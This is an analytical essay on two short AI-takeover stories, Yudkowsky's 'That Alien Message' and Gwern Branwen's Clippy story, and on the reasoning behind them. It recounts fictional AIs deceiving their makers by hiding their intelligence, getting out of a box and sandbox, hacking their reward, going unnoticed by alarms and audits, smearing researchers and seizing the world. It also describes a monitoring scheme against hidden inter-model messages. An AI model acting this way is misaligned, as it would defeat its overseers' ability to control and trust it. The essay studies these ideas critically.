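# Short fiction about AI takeover by writers on AI alignment

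## The stories and the three questions asked about them

Since 2008, people who write about AI alignment have also written short stories in which an artificial mind takes over the world. AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to use their abilities in line with human intentions and values. Most writing about it consists of essays, technical papers and long forum arguments, and the stories appeared in the same places for the same readers. The two best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) and Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), called "the Clippy story" here.

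### Two stories, fourteen years apart

*That Alien Message* casts humanity as the AI. It opens on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and the stars have begun to flicker in a code. Over many generations, people work out that the flickers are pictures from outside, that their universe is a simulation, and that the beings who run it are slow and not very bright. They learn those beings' psychology, persuade them to grant internet access, and get microscopic machines built in the outside world. Only three days have passed for the aliens, who never notice.

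Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has worked on the dangers of AI since the early 2000s. He posted *That Alien Message* on 22 May 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog about reasoning and its errors to which the economist Robin Hanson also contributed. Its readers came for the essays, and the next spring one of them, Zahra (2009), was trying to summarize each of Yudkowsky's posts in a sentence. The story belongs to a run of posts about how scientists use evidence, and the later book edition still prints it between two essays, "Einstein's Speed" and "My Childhood Role Model".

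In the Clippy story, a researcher at MoogleBook, an imaginary technology company, starts a routine training run and goes out to the bars. Overnight the system, HQU, becomes far more capable than a system its size should be. It comes across an old text about a villainous AI called Clippy and starts to act on the small chance that it is that AI. It copies itself onto the internet, steals money and computers, and within a month nothing on Earth is left to stop it.

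Branwen, a pseudonymous independent researcher who writes at length about what happens as neural networks grow, published *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* in March 2022 on the personal site gwern.net. It was also posted on LessWrong, the forum that replaced Overcoming Bias as the home of such arguments. The LessWrong post drew 121 comments and includes a note that the story began as a reply to a discussion thread. The title refers both to the animated paperclip that interrupted users of old versions of Microsoft Office with offers of help and to making paperclips, alignment writers' stock example of a pointless goal that a powerful AI might pursue.

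Branwen has kept revising the story. The opening still shown on LessWrong mentions "anomalously high performance values", which the current version changes to "anomalously high gain of function". A line in the current version may therefore not date from 2022, which matters when someone credits the story with foresight.

### The ideas both authors take for granted

An AI takeover happens when an AI system gains control of the world against people's wishes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, uses a broader term, "loss of control", for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. These scenarios include takeovers, but also cases in which no AI ends up in charge of anything.

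A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. This is a much higher standard than "artificial general intelligence", which, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, only has to equal people at all or almost all such tasks.

People who agree that a takeover is possible still disagree about how fast it would come. A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it within hours, days or weeks. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains why the speed matters. If the rise is gradual, everyone can see that something enormous is happening before it becomes dangerous, and there is time to test AIs slightly below human level and to involve governments. A hard takeoff leaves no time for this. But a gradual rise also goes through the usual channels, so it is as muddled and hard to steer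 as everything else that goes through them.

People who expect a hard takeoff differ on what would cause it. *Foom & Doom 1*, a later defence of the view, describes a new and far more compute-efficient kind of AI arriving suddenly in an unprepared world. Branwen took on the narrower task of imagining a hard takeoff using only the kinds of neural network and the effects of scale that researchers already knew. The humans in *That Alien Message* out-think their alien keepers from the start, so strictly speaking the story has no takeoff, though the aliens still get only three days.

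Boxing means keeping an AI cut off from the outside world except through a narrow, watched channel. The hope is that even a very capable system can do little harm if it can only exchange messages with its keepers. Yudkowsky's humans plan how to talk the aliens into letting them "out of the box". Engineers more often speak of a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer where a program can run without touching anything else. HQU trains in a sandbox that is not fully sealed, because MoogleBook wants systems that can use real websites and so gives them live internet access for practice.

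The Clippy story also assumes that the reader knows roughly how a language model learns. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units with a number, called a weight, on each connection. In the first stage of training, the network receives a stretch of text and guesses what comes next. An algorithm compares the guess with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more likely next time. This is repeated over billions or trillions of examples. The weights come to encode whatever helps with prediction, including the rules of grammar and facts such as the capital of France, without anyone entering them by hand. The text comes largely from the internet, so it includes fiction, some of it about AI. A network that predicts a villain's next line well has learned, in some form, how villains talk and plan. It is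 much less clear how this affects the behaviour of the finished system, and Branwen's plot depends on one possible answer.

Developers then refine the network in a second stage, often by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, they score the network's outputs, and the algorithm shifts the weights so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more common. The score is called the reward, a slightly misleading name because nothing in the training procedure guarantees that the finished system cares about that number. HQU does come to care about it and little else.

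Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a program rewarded for writing code that passes tests might edit the tests. Branwen uses the term in his story. HQU's model of the world includes the computers that calculate its reward, and HQU works out that whoever controls those computers can set the reward as high as they like.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Branwen measures it in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. In the story, an international agreement requires developers to report any training run above 50,000 petaflop-days, about 4.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and HQU's run stays below that threshold.

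### What separates them from films about robots

Alignment researchers have an awkward relationship with science fiction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, observes that the idea of AI destroying humanity first became popular as a science-fiction trope, that news coverage has favored sensational versions of it, and that this put some academics off the subject. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyzes the reasoning of people who argue about AI risk in public, reports an opposite complaint. It attributes to two speakers the view that a century of robot-takeover fiction has taught audiences to see such a takeover as the logical next step. On that view, public fear of AI comes from cultural habit rather than from an assessment of the risk.

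Both complaints could also apply to Yudkowsky and Branwen. Their plots are no more sober than Hollywood's (the Clippy story has hijacked drones, nuclear missiles and swarms of nanomachines). But the two writers are prepared to defend their ideas, while a film-maker doesn't have to explain whether a killer robot could exist. Yudkowsky thinks the danger is real and wrote for people who would say so if they thought his reasoning was bad. Halfway through *That Alien Message* he stops the plot, asks "My moral?", and argues in his own voice for a page or so about how much a mind could in theory learn from limited data before resuming the story.

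Branwen presents the argument alongside the Clippy story, in a bibliography and an annotated version full of links to research papers. Branwen's stated aim is modest, to stretch the reader's imagination and "defamiliarize the 2022 state of machine learning", which means making familiar technology look strange enough to think about afresh. Branwen doesn't estimate how likely the story's events are. But readers can check the linked papers, and some on LessWrong soon disputed whether a particular paper supported the phrase that linked to it.

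### Three questions

What did the fiction convey that argument did not? This is easier to ask of Yudkowsky's story than of most, because LessWrong later republished his old posts with summaries. The three-sentence summary in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* keeps the point about evidence, that Einstein was still very inefficient in absolute terms and that a huge team going over a transmission bit by bit could get to something like Galileo's account of gravity from a frame or two. It omits the simulation, the box and the three days. If readers took something from the story that three sentences of argument could not have given them, it is probably in the omitted material. That material may also have only made the point easier to remember.

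One question is how technically grounded the stories were, and different stories need different checks. Yudkowsky's central claim is about what a mind could infer in principle, so mathematics and small trials with real puzzles are relevant. Branwen combines a series of methods from the research literature, so the relevant evidence is the papers and what AI systems have done since 2022. Even if every result he cites is correct, the methods may not work together as the story describes.

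Readers left a fair amount of evidence of what they did with the stories' details. The posts that link back to *That Alien Message* include a contest to decode a made-up alien message (2022), an investigation of whether a superintelligence could deduce general relativity from a falling apple (2023), and an animated version (2024). Readers who take up a story's details may be testing the story or only embellishing it, depending on which details they pick.

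### Essential and illustrative details

A detail is essential if the story's claim about the world fails without it, and illustrative if the author could swap it for another and the claim would still hold.

In *That Alien Message*, computers melt whenever someone tries to build a really powerful AI. Yudkowsky says in an aside that this "isn't really important to the story". It keeps flesh-and-blood people around for the seventy years in which the first pictures arrive, and another device could do the same. The story does depend on people working out the physics of the outside world from a handful of pictures. If even a superb mind could learn very little from so little data, Yudkowsky's moral would be wrong and the people would lack the knowledge they need to escape.

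The matching case in the Clippy story is the moment when HQU pulls ahead. Branwen lists several possible causes, each with a "perhaps": a one-line fix, a deeper network, a repaired fault in how memories are stored, a faulty processor that gives HQU too many resources, and a clever design that humans abandoned thirty years earlier. Branwen then moves on with "Whatever it is". Each cause is illustrative, since any of them could be removed, but it is essential that something makes an ordinary training run capable of jumping that far past expectations. The flaw in a cryptocurrency that pays for Clippy's first rented computers works in the same way. Another theft would serve, but the takeover stalls unless Clippy has some way of getting a great deal of compute.

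Whether a detail is essential or only illustrative depends on the claim being considered. If the claim is that a hard takeoff could come from known methods, the passage where HQU reads about a fictional Clippy is illustrative, because simple reward-seeking would drive the same plot. The passage is essential if the claim is that stories about bad AI can make real AI bad.

An author can also abuse the distinction by declaring each refuted detail illustrative, until no claim is left to test. Some writers address this by labelling details as illustrative in advance. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a policy paper on how the US government would detect and respond to AI-related threats, includes a "hypothetical takeover story" in which AI agents research new weapons, and notes in a footnote that the way a highly intelligent system would attempt a takeover is very uncertain. Yudkowsky's aside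 about melting computers and Branwen's "perhaps" similarly label single details, but most of the other details in the two stories have no such label.

### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence answers all three questions, and much confusion about these stories comes from using evidence for one question to answer another. For example, the fact that readers found a scenario convincing is not evidence about whether it could happen.

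| Evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|
| The texts of the stories | What the authors claimed, and which details they marked as optional |
| Theory of learning from fiction | Under what conditions an invented event can justify a belief about the real world |
| Calculations and decoding contests | Whether a feat of inference is possible in principle, and how people fare on small versions of it |
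| The record of real AI systems | Which steps in a plot have counterparts outside fiction, and under what conditions they occurred |
| Experiments on language models | Whether training on text about badly behaved AI changes how a model behaves |
| Readers' recorded responses | What the readers who wrote something down took up, disputed or built on |
| Experiments on readers | Whether reading a story shifts beliefs, compared with reading an argument or nothing |

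## What "That Alien Message" says

About half of *That Alien Message* describes people puzzling over data. Some stars change, one each second, becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer, and the changes line up in time only for observers on Earth. Reading each brightening as a one and each dimming as a zero gives a string of bits. Some respected thinkers in the story warn against calling it a message, because anyone who can alter stars and wants to talk could have used a big flashlight. Most people start working on the bits anyway.

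### From flicker to physics

They begin by looking for repetition. Two random strings of 32 bits differ in about 16 places, but the first 32 bits from the sky differ from the next 32 in only seven, which suggests a natural unit of 32 bits. Some eight-bit patterns are more common than others within these units, so each unit is probably four eight-bit numbers. After 16,384 bits, or about four and a half hours, the whole sequence nearly repeats. Since 16,384 is 512 times 32, the data seem to form rows of 512 cells, with each cell resembling the one above it as well as the one beside it, as in a picture sent as one long line of numbers.

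Cells side by side resemble each other more closely than cells one above the other. This counts against the obvious guess, a flat colour picture made by creatures who see four primary colours, because direction shouldn't matter in a flat picture on an even grid. The stars stop after 256 rows, and two theories remain after years of study. One is that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space where three dimensions behave differently from the other two (Yudkowsky writes "3+2"). The other is that it is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change step by step under a fixed rule.

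Every so often, Yudkowsky's scientists show a group of brilliant students only the first 32 rows, then check how well the students' models predict the other 224. They do this because a theory with enough adjustable parts can fit almost any data used to build it, so a good fit to all 256 rows would prove little. New students keep arriving at the same two theories, and none finds one that predicts better.

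Ten years later a second grid begins. Its first 128 bits, about two minutes of flickering, are enough to rule out the automaton theory. The new grid looks like the old one with some objects slightly moved, not like the next step of any proposed automaton. One picture gives positions, two give velocities and three give accelerations, and the third grid forces a major revision of the physics. The fourth could have shown accelerations changing, but it adds little. The fifth, sixth and seventh look much as the theory predicts. People still can't write down laws complete enough to run a universe, but they have worked out the main equations of motion from three pictures, about 1.6 megabytes of data.

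### How the aliens give themselves away

Thousands of years and many frames later, the pictures show creatures moving objects with some tentacles and making signs with others, trying to teach humanity the word "rock". People who have already worked out the creatures' physics conclude that the creatures have badly underestimated them and are probably not very bright. They also notice that the creatures can change the stars: "That much power and that much stupidity seems like a dangerous combination."

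The humans then ask how evolution could produce aliens who are so stupid but still have technology. They conclude that the aliens reproduce asexually, occasionally swapping genes and brain content, and work out the aliens' psychology from that. They are fairly sure that their own universe is a simulation on an alien computer. They decide to act stupid and not to probe the simulation for bugs, in case they shut themselves down. Most of the species goes into frozen storage while a crew of nine cloned geniuses keeps watch. After a million years, the aliens finally explain how to signal back.

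Yudkowsky covers the takeover in a few paragraphs. Once on the aliens' internet, the humans break into computers and read physics papers, learning more from the experiments than the aliens had. Using stolen computing resources as money, they get one unsuspecting alien to combine the ingredients for the first microscopic machines, which build better ones. Yudkowsky doesn't say what happens to the aliens afterwards.

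### Half a billion years in three days

One grid holds 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, which take about 48.5 days to arrive at one a second. By the end of the story three alien days have passed, and half a billion years on Earth. The ratio is

(5 × 10<sup>8</sup> × 365.25) / 3 ≈ 6 × 10<sup>10</sup>,

so human thought runs about sixty billion times faster than the aliens can follow. For each row below Yudkowsky supplies one of the two durations, or the bit count behind it, and the ratio gives the other, if alien minutes and days are as long as ours.

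| Event | Time on Earth | Time for the aliens |
|---|---|---|
| One grid arrives | 48.5 days | 69 microseconds |
| Gap between grids | 10 years | 5 milliseconds |
| The period of the seven grids | 70 years | 36 milliseconds |
| Wait for a way to reply | 1 million years | 9 minutes |
| Studying the aliens and winning internet access | 3.5 million years | 30 minutes |
| Working out the alien network | 580,000 years | 5 minutes |
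| Whole story | 500 million years | 3 days |

The last three steps before the break-in add up to about 44 alien minutes, roughly one percent of the three days. Yudkowsky doesn't account for the rest, but the only slow things left in the plot are alien laboratories, alien mail and the alien who mixes the vials. Thinking takes the humans almost no alien time. They spend nearly all their time waiting for aliens to do physical work, and can act "at a reasonable speed" only once they have their own machines.

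One commenter thought this timeline ruined the moral. The humans work out their physics from three frames, then receive about 100,000 more before anyone tells them how to answer. Yudkowsky's text contains a reply, that a redundant message can't convey more than its compressed version. Once a theory predicts the next picture well, seeing that picture adds little information, however clever the viewer. But this also limits what the plot can show about learning from little evidence. The humans can infer from a few pictures what kind of world is out there. To take over, they also need thousands of years of further frames, a conversation, the alien internet and the results of alien experiments.

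### Which side the reader is on

In the first half, Yudkowsky writes about the people on this Earth in the third person. He then interrupts the plot with a short essay, where the "we" in "We would think of it" means our own civilization. When the plot resumes, he calls the people in the story "we" too, and the alien they dupe "it". The reader has spent several pages rooting for clever, patient scientists before anyone mentions a box and it becomes clear that the scientists stand for the AI, and the dim creatures with tentacles for the people who built it. Several early readers admitted that they hadn't seen this coming.

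An AI that takes over in three days sounds like magic from the outside, but the story shows those days from the inside, as half a billion years of mostly tedious work. The reversal also makes the AI's powers of inference easier to believe, since a reader who doubts that a machine could work out physics from a few images has just seen people do it in steps that each make sense.

I think the story is most persuasive about deception. Nobody in it is wicked, and nobody has to argue for lying to the aliens. The humans live on a computer belonging to powerful, foolish strangers who could switch it off, so hiding their intelligence seems prudent. Most readers would probably do the same. If they accept that an AI could be in the same position, they have accepted that it might deceive its makers without malice.

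That last step is weaker than the story makes it feel. People already fear death and care about their children. An AI would need some goal that being switched off would frustrate, and the story can't show that it would have one, because the story's AI is made of human beings. Another commenter doubted that even humans would be hostile. He thought they might want to get out of the box, but expected them to be happy to cooperate with their simulators rather than want to destroy them. A later reader answered that the simulated people would at least want control of the hardware they ran on, and that its owners might well treat this as an attack.

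Sympathy for the humans also leads readers toward a conclusion Yudkowsky did not want, that an AI in their position would deserve its freedom. He wants readers to use the humans' point of view to predict what an AI might do, but the plot invites both conclusions equally. A commenter asked how moral it would have been to make half a billion years' worth of thinking beings act only as three days' worth of rock enthusiasts would wish. Yudkowsky replied that it would be immoral, and that for this reason a "Friendly AI", his term for an AI built to be reliably good for people, should not be a person at all.

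### The essay in the middle

In the essay, Yudkowsky argues that Einstein used data far less efficiently than a "Bayesian superintelligence" would, meaning an ideal reasoner that revises its beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. He says that if it watched a falling apple through a webcam, it would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame.

People sometimes told Yudkowsky that there is a theoretical limit to what anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data. He agrees that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, that repetition adds nothing, and that a bit carries no information about a quantity with which it has no correlation. But he complains that people hear "limit" and imagine something modest. At the maximum rate, the bits of one grid could pick out a single possibility from 2<sup>4,194,304</sup> equally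 likely ones, a number with more than a million digits. The grid in the story is highly redundant and would fall far short of that, but the limit is still far above what a physicist usually gets from half a megabyte.

Yudkowsky's ideal is Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that considers every possible program, gives more weight to shorter ones, and drops those that contradict the data. No computer could carry it out. Yudkowsky says his fictional civilization doesn't begin to approach it. He would bet at moderate odds that no superintelligence will come close either, but says he doesn't trust himself to set such limits.

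Nobody in the story mentions apples, Einstein's efficiency or the halving rule. The essay has no makers, box, lie or takeover, and it doesn't say that a mind this good at inference would be dangerous. It barely mentions speed, except to say that our civilization would get "ten years to analyze each frame". Yudkowsky connects the two halves only in the final paragraph of the story, where the aliens' would-be rationalists repeat the line about a bound on information without seeing what it means for them.

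### The same claims without the aliens

Yudkowsky had argued the point about evidence the day before, in *Einstein's Speed* (2008). He wrote that Einstein had almost no data for general relativity except a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which Einstein used only as a final check. But Einstein did have the other laws of physics. He noticed, for example, that nobody in a closed room should be able to measure the room's absolute speed, extended the idea to acceleration, and asked what law of gravity would fit. Yudkowsky described this as learning from data at a higher level, since Einstein inferred the general character of physical law from laws already known.

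This supports the story's example of the humans better than its example of the webcam. The humans also start with a developed physics and all of mathematics, and ask which variation on that physics would fit the grids. A mind that had only three frames of an apple would have no other laws to generalize from, so it would have to search through far more possibilities.

Yudkowsky also hedges more in *Einstein's Speed*. He says armchair reasoning has often failed, but looks more reliable in hindsight because people remember whoever reached the answer first on the least evidence. He still claims that Einstein reasoned this way for years without making a mistake that needed new data to correct. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, objected in the comments that Einstein had spent over a year on a wrong approach, and that his failure to match Mercury's orbit was one of the things that led him back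 to the right one. Yudkowsky's own story is closer to Aaronson's version, since the automaton theory holds up under ten years of scrutiny by the best minds on Earth until a new grid disproves it.

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), published the day after the story, Yudkowsky explained why he had written about a civilization. He thought that if he had described a superintelligence in a box with a webcam, readers would have asked how it could know what to make of a two-dimensional picture. They would have imagined a ghost to whom nobody had explained pictures, and wouldn't have tried the problem themselves. He thought fiction could get readers to apply their own ingenuity to the machine's problem.

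The rest of *My Childhood Role Model* is about how far intelligence might extend. Yudkowsky used to draw a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein crowded together at the left, and a long empty stretch to their right. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw it in 2006, he said that Einstein belonged far to the right. Yudkowsky also calculates that if an important insight takes five minutes, a person who is awake sixteen hours a day has time for 5,760 a month, though nobody comes anywhere near that.

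He admits there that the humans' scheme was what occurred to him "on first sitting down to the problem". He treats it as a minimum, since a superintelligence should do at least as well as one writer. This argument holds only if the scheme would succeed, and a plan that is easy to think of can still fail. In the same essay he warns that when you imagine what a superintelligence would say, you hear "only your own mind talking".

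Yudkowsky made the argument for speed at the end of the year, when he and Hanson debated how suddenly AI might overtake people. He relied mainly on self-improvement. If a designer of fixed ability improves a product at a steady rate m, its quality after time t is y = mt. If the product is also the designer, the rate of improvement is proportional to its quality, so dy/dt = my and y = e<sup>mt</sup>. He expected a real system either to stall or to improve even faster than that, and thought a rise slow enough for people to keep up with would require an unlikely coincidence. A reader objected that m can take any value, so the equation doesn't show whether growth would be fast or slow. Yudkowsky said he was not making a numerical forecast.

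*That Alien Message* contains no self-improvement. Its humans never redesign their own minds, and their computers melt if they try to build better ones. The humans win by thinking quickly, for a long time, with very good but ordinary brains. The story can still worry a reader who rejects the December argument, but it gives no reason to expect runaway improvement.

In the December post, Yudkowsky compared a processor's two billion steps a second with a neuron's hundred or so firings, a ratio of twenty million to one, and even that compares single steps rather than whole thoughts. The story's ratio of sixty billion to one is about 3,000 times larger, but the exact figure is illustrative. At twenty million to one, three days would still allow about 160,000 years to plan an escape.

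### What Yudkowsky takes for granted

The humans stay united for half a billion years. A hundred million people serve in turn on the crew, and nobody warns the aliens or starts a rival plan. Yudkowsky accounts for this in one sentence, with clones "known to work well together" and some unspecified computer safeguards. A single program with a single aim might be united automatically, but the story gives no argument that many copies, or several systems with different training, would stay united.

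The humans also face no rival mind, since the aliens have no fast thinker of their own to keep watch and the melting hardware prevents one from appearing on Earth. The melting doesn't affect Yudkowsky's point about evidence, but it matters more to the takeover than he acknowledges, because it keeps any new AI from pursuing its own aims inside the simulation while the humans wait.

The humans have to persuade the aliens to give them internet access, which is the step that any scheme for boxing an AI is meant to prevent. The story doesn't show how they do it. Yudkowsky says only that it is "not difficult in an absolute sense" because the aliens aren't very bright.

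The aliens own the computer, but in three days none of them pauses it, reads its memory or wonders what is going on inside. One sceptical commenter concluded that nobody should build something as clever as billions of very smart people, run it at enormous speed and then ignore it. Another reader replied that other arrangements aren't safe just because this one is dangerous. That is correct, but it doesn't refute the sceptic, because the story shows only what happens to makers who don't check on what they built.

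A commenter raised another problem with the physics. The humans believe that the alien universe allows far more powerful computers than theirs does, yet they use their own computers to work out the aliens' equivalent of protein folding in about a century. He argued that if alien chemistry uses all that extra power, no computer on Earth could simulate it. Someone replied that the proteins needn't use the extra power. The first commenter suspected that evolution would have found a use for it, but then withdrew, saying he was out of his depth.

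## What the Clippy story says

Yudkowsky didn't explain how an AI might acquire a goal that sets it against its makers, or why its makers wouldn't be watching it. Branwen tries to explain both in *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, using only known kinds of neural network and known effects of scale.

Branwen's limit applies to the kinds of network and the general effects of making them bigger, and within it he allows a good deal of progress. The story takes place in an unspecified future year, on AI chips several generations newer than those of 2022, and its researchers no longer worry about "catastrophic forgetting", the tendency of a network to lose old skills as it learns new ones. One admiring summary, *Clippy²*, therefore overstates the limit by saying that the story assumes no software that hasn't been invented yet and no computing power beyond what already exists.

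### From one second to one century

The story has nine headings, from "1 Second" to "1 Century". Most of the text is under "1 Day" and "1 Week", and "1 Week" has subheadings for eight days, Friday to Friday. "1 Month" has a few sentences. "1 Year", "1 Decade" and "1 Century" have nothing under them, presumably because nobody is left by then.

A peer reviewer's request sets off the takeover. The MoogleBook researcher has submitted a paper on automated search for AI designs, and the reviewer wants error bars and larger batches because a few of the old runs did suspiciously well. (A batch is the set of examples a network processes before each adjustment of its weights.) The researcher thinks the worry is silly but starts another run to satisfy the request. The reviewer was right about the odd runs, but the new run leads to the end of the world. Branwen later reveals that the large batches steadied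 HQU's training and helped it become so capable.

HQU comes out of evolutionary search. A program assembles candidate AIs from basic operations such as multiplying grids of numbers, tests them on games and other tasks, and builds on those that earn the most reward. Branwen admits that this is about as stupid as an optimization process can be and still work. The search succeeds in the story because a good network design is short enough for a nearly blind search to find. HQU reinvents layered networks, then the standard method of training them, then a faster rule that adjusts the weights in the middle of a task. The system copies the weights from the end of each attempt, or episode, into the next, so HQU keeps what it has learned. One LessWrong reader of *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* knew many of the papers but still couldn't work out how these layers of search and learning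 fit together.

MoogleBook wants agents, systems that act, because it finds them more useful than systems that only answer questions. HQU therefore plays games, uses websites, writes programs and tunes smaller AI models. From this it learns that the general way to solve a problem is to seize control of the environment. It also practises predicting text, which requires it to guess what sort of writer produced the text. A model given a badly written opening will continue it badly, and one given code with subtle security holes will add more. The plot soon depends on this behaviour.

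At three in the morning, HQU suddenly gets much better at a whole class of problems. Branwen calls this "grokking", the researchers' term for when a network that already fits its training examples abruptly finds a more general solution. MoogleBook's graphs average over all the tasks, so they show only a small bump, and nobody is looking at them. HQU now has a concept of itself as an agent in a world. It realizes that it is in training, that each task has a reward, and that the reward is software much like the software it has already learned to manipulate.

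### How HQU comes to think it might be Clippy

HQU next gets a scrap of old web text to predict. Censors had filtered MoogleBook's data for politically sensitive terms, but apparently not for "paperclip". The text is a dialogue with an evil AI called Clippy about how a powerful AI might behave well at first and later make a "treacherous turn" to some arbitrary goal.

To predict what Clippy will say, HQU has to model Clippy's motives and circumstances. The makers of an AI like Clippy would have trained it on many random tasks and patched its behaviour without solving the alignment problem, and HQU's own history looks just like that. The thought "I am Clippy" slightly improves HQU's predictions, so HQU keeps it. HQU knows that the text is fiction, but people often write fiction about real things, so it gives the idea that it is Clippy a probability of perhaps 0.001%.

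A later text reviews a game about paperclips. HQU plays Clippy's part through to the end, where Clippy seizes the computers that set its reward, turns the reward up, and takes over the world so that nobody can ever interrupt it. The part of HQU's network that estimates rewards gives this ending a higher estimate than any reward HQU has received before. HQU understands that its makers would call this reward hacking, but it doesn't care.

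HQU is now comparing expected values, which means multiplying each possible reward by its probability. Suppose *p* is the probability that HQU is Clippy, *R* is the reward from a successful takeover, and *r* is what HQU would give up by behaving as Clippy would. Behaving like Clippy pays if

*pR* > *r*.

With *p* at one in 100,000, the takeover has to be worth more than 100,000 times what HQU gives up, and HQU estimates that it is worth far more than that. Anyone who follows expected value strictly will give up almost anything for a tiny chance of a large enough prize, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging.

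HQU's choices begin to drift towards what Clippy would do, such as learning to break into computers, and HQU treats the drift as evidence that it is Clippy. By Bayes's rule, an observation multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by how much more likely the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Clippy is more likely than a safe AI to practise hacking, so HQU raises its estimate of the odds that it is Clippy, and then acts a little more like Clippy. The probability reaches 0.1% and keeps rising by "1 log odds per wallclock hour". If Branwen means natural logarithms, HQU would need about seven more hours to reach 50%.

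HQU comes across a badly built website and asks itself what Clippy would do. Clippy, unlike a safe AI, would break in and escape. HQU breaks in, and after that it can hardly believe it is anything but Clippy.

This inference is circular. HQU drifts towards hacking because it has already calculated that even a slight chance of being Clippy makes hacking worthwhile. A system that was not Clippy but had made the same calculation would drift the same way, so the drift is not evidence for either possibility. Branwen calls HQU's first thought "delusional". The inference can still be dangerous, because there is no hidden fact about HQU's identity for it to get wrong, and an AI that escapes and takes over the world to raise its own reward is Clippy in every way that matters to its victims.

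It is also odd that the reward depends on being Clippy, since any AI in control of those computers could set its own reward. The old text is useful to HQU because it contains a plan. One LessWrong reader suggested filling the internet with plausible stories about friendly AIs, so that a system like HQU would recognize itself in those instead. Another replied that HQU copies Clippy because Clippy's takeover looks likely to earn HQU a high reward, and a friendly AI's behaviour doesn't. On that reading, an AI gets ideas for actions from fiction and chooses among them by expected reward. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models take on roles from such text.

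Readers also objected that if HQU could set its reward to infinity, a moment of that reward would be worth as much as an eternity, so HQU would have no reason to guard its computers forever. Any plan with some chance of reaching infinity would look as good as any other, so HQU could just as well do nothing. One reader suggested that HQU's number format might not include infinity, but another pointed out that the standard computer format for decimal numbers does. Branwen's plot needs a reward that is enormous but finite, so that more time always brings more reward.

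### Why Clippy hurries

Clippy copies itself to an outside computer. MoogleBook's alarms don't go off, because 50 terabytes is too little data for anyone there to notice. The training episode ends with a reward of zero, which would look strange beside HQU's near-perfect scores, but MoogleBook has no auditor to check them.

Clippy then has to choose between hiding and hurrying. Working quietly for years or decades would give it a better chance of success if nobody has noticed the escape. But anyone who has noticed only has to find one copy, and Clippy assumes that whoever trained it kept careful logs. It feels sure that it got away, because it is still running, but it decides to hurry because it can't be certain, "and the rewards are enormous".

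This decision is what makes the takeoff a hard one. Branwen calls it the biggest mistake Clippy will ever make, but arguably one that any rational entity would make in its position. That is too generous. Suppose *q* is the chance that somebody has noticed, and that hurrying works equally well either way, while hiding works only if nobody has. Hurrying is then the better plan when

*s*<sub>fast</sub> > (1 − *q*) × *s*<sub>slow</sub>,

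where each *s* is that plan's chance of success. The reward doesn't appear, because success brings the same reward on either plan. If Clippy is nearly certain that nobody noticed, *q* is close to zero, and it should hide unless hurrying is almost as safe.

One commenter on *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* thought Clippy would have been much safer staying quiet. It could have spent its stolen money on specialized equipment, whereas acting openly created a substantial risk that people would panic and shut everything down. A little later, Branwen gives Clippy a better reason to hurry, when it decides against earning money honestly because every moment of delay reduces its reward. Even so, a machine that expects to collect rewards forever loses little by waiting ten years, unless it cares much less about later rewards than earlier ones.

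The Clippies reason similarly on the last page. They believe that the universe is empty, but they can't be completely sure, "and the rewards are astronomical". The remaining missiles launch all over Earth, presumably to carry them into space. HQU also started thinking about Clippy because of a remote possibility with a huge payoff. The man who trained HQU, by contrast, wakes up worried about his settings and tells himself that it will be fine because it always is.

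### A week of growth

The money from the cryptocurrency theft pays for rented computers, and Clippy uses synthetic faces on video calls to get past the sales staff. It spends $50 million an hour, so its several hundred million dollars would last less than a day. Scattered machines with slow connections are bad at training a new model from scratch but good at search, which means trying many possible moves and seeing where they lead. Clippy's search finds a flaw in very widely used software, and by the end of Sunday it is running on about a billion devices. Branwen starts calling it "Clippæ", a mock-Latin plural.

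On Monday the copies attack the people most likely to stop them. They get security and AI researchers into trouble with fake posts in the researchers' own style, and feed everyone else tailored conspiracy theories. They build imitations of presidents to find out what will frighten the real ones. A copy that writes one reply a second can keep 3,600 people arguing by answering each of them once an hour.

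Meanwhile the copies practise in simulated environments. Branwen puts their combined rate at up to a billion seconds of experience per second, which is 31.7 years a second, or 114,077 years an hour. Clippæ's copies gain this experience in parallel and need several hours to pool what they have learned, whereas Yudkowsky's humans, who fit half a billion years into three alien days, lived through one long history in which each generation could build on the last.

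They capture a secret supercomputer on Tuesday and spend much of the week training a larger successor, Clippy2. On Thursday people finally cut off large parts of the internet, and Clippy2 is ready the same day. Branwen covers the extinction of humanity quickly, with a passage on nanomachines and then a long list of things people are supposed to do but don't, from eating right to handling nuclear weapons properly.

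### The safe system and the rules

One AI in the story, LevAIthan, works as its designers intended. It belongs to a government laboratory and is about a hundred times HQU's size. Its builders used an approach called factored cognition, splitting it into many models, each less capable than a person, which pass their work to one another in English or human-readable code. To keep the models from hiding messages in that work, the builders randomly replace some of them with humans or with older models that no longer learn, neither of which would understand a secret code shared by the current models.

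But the people who make LevAIthan safe also slow it down. Branwen cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job you can't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can go. If a fraction *h* of the work has to go at human speed, the whole job can go at most 1/*h* times faster. If people do just 1% of the work, the speedup is at most a hundredfold, however fast the models are.

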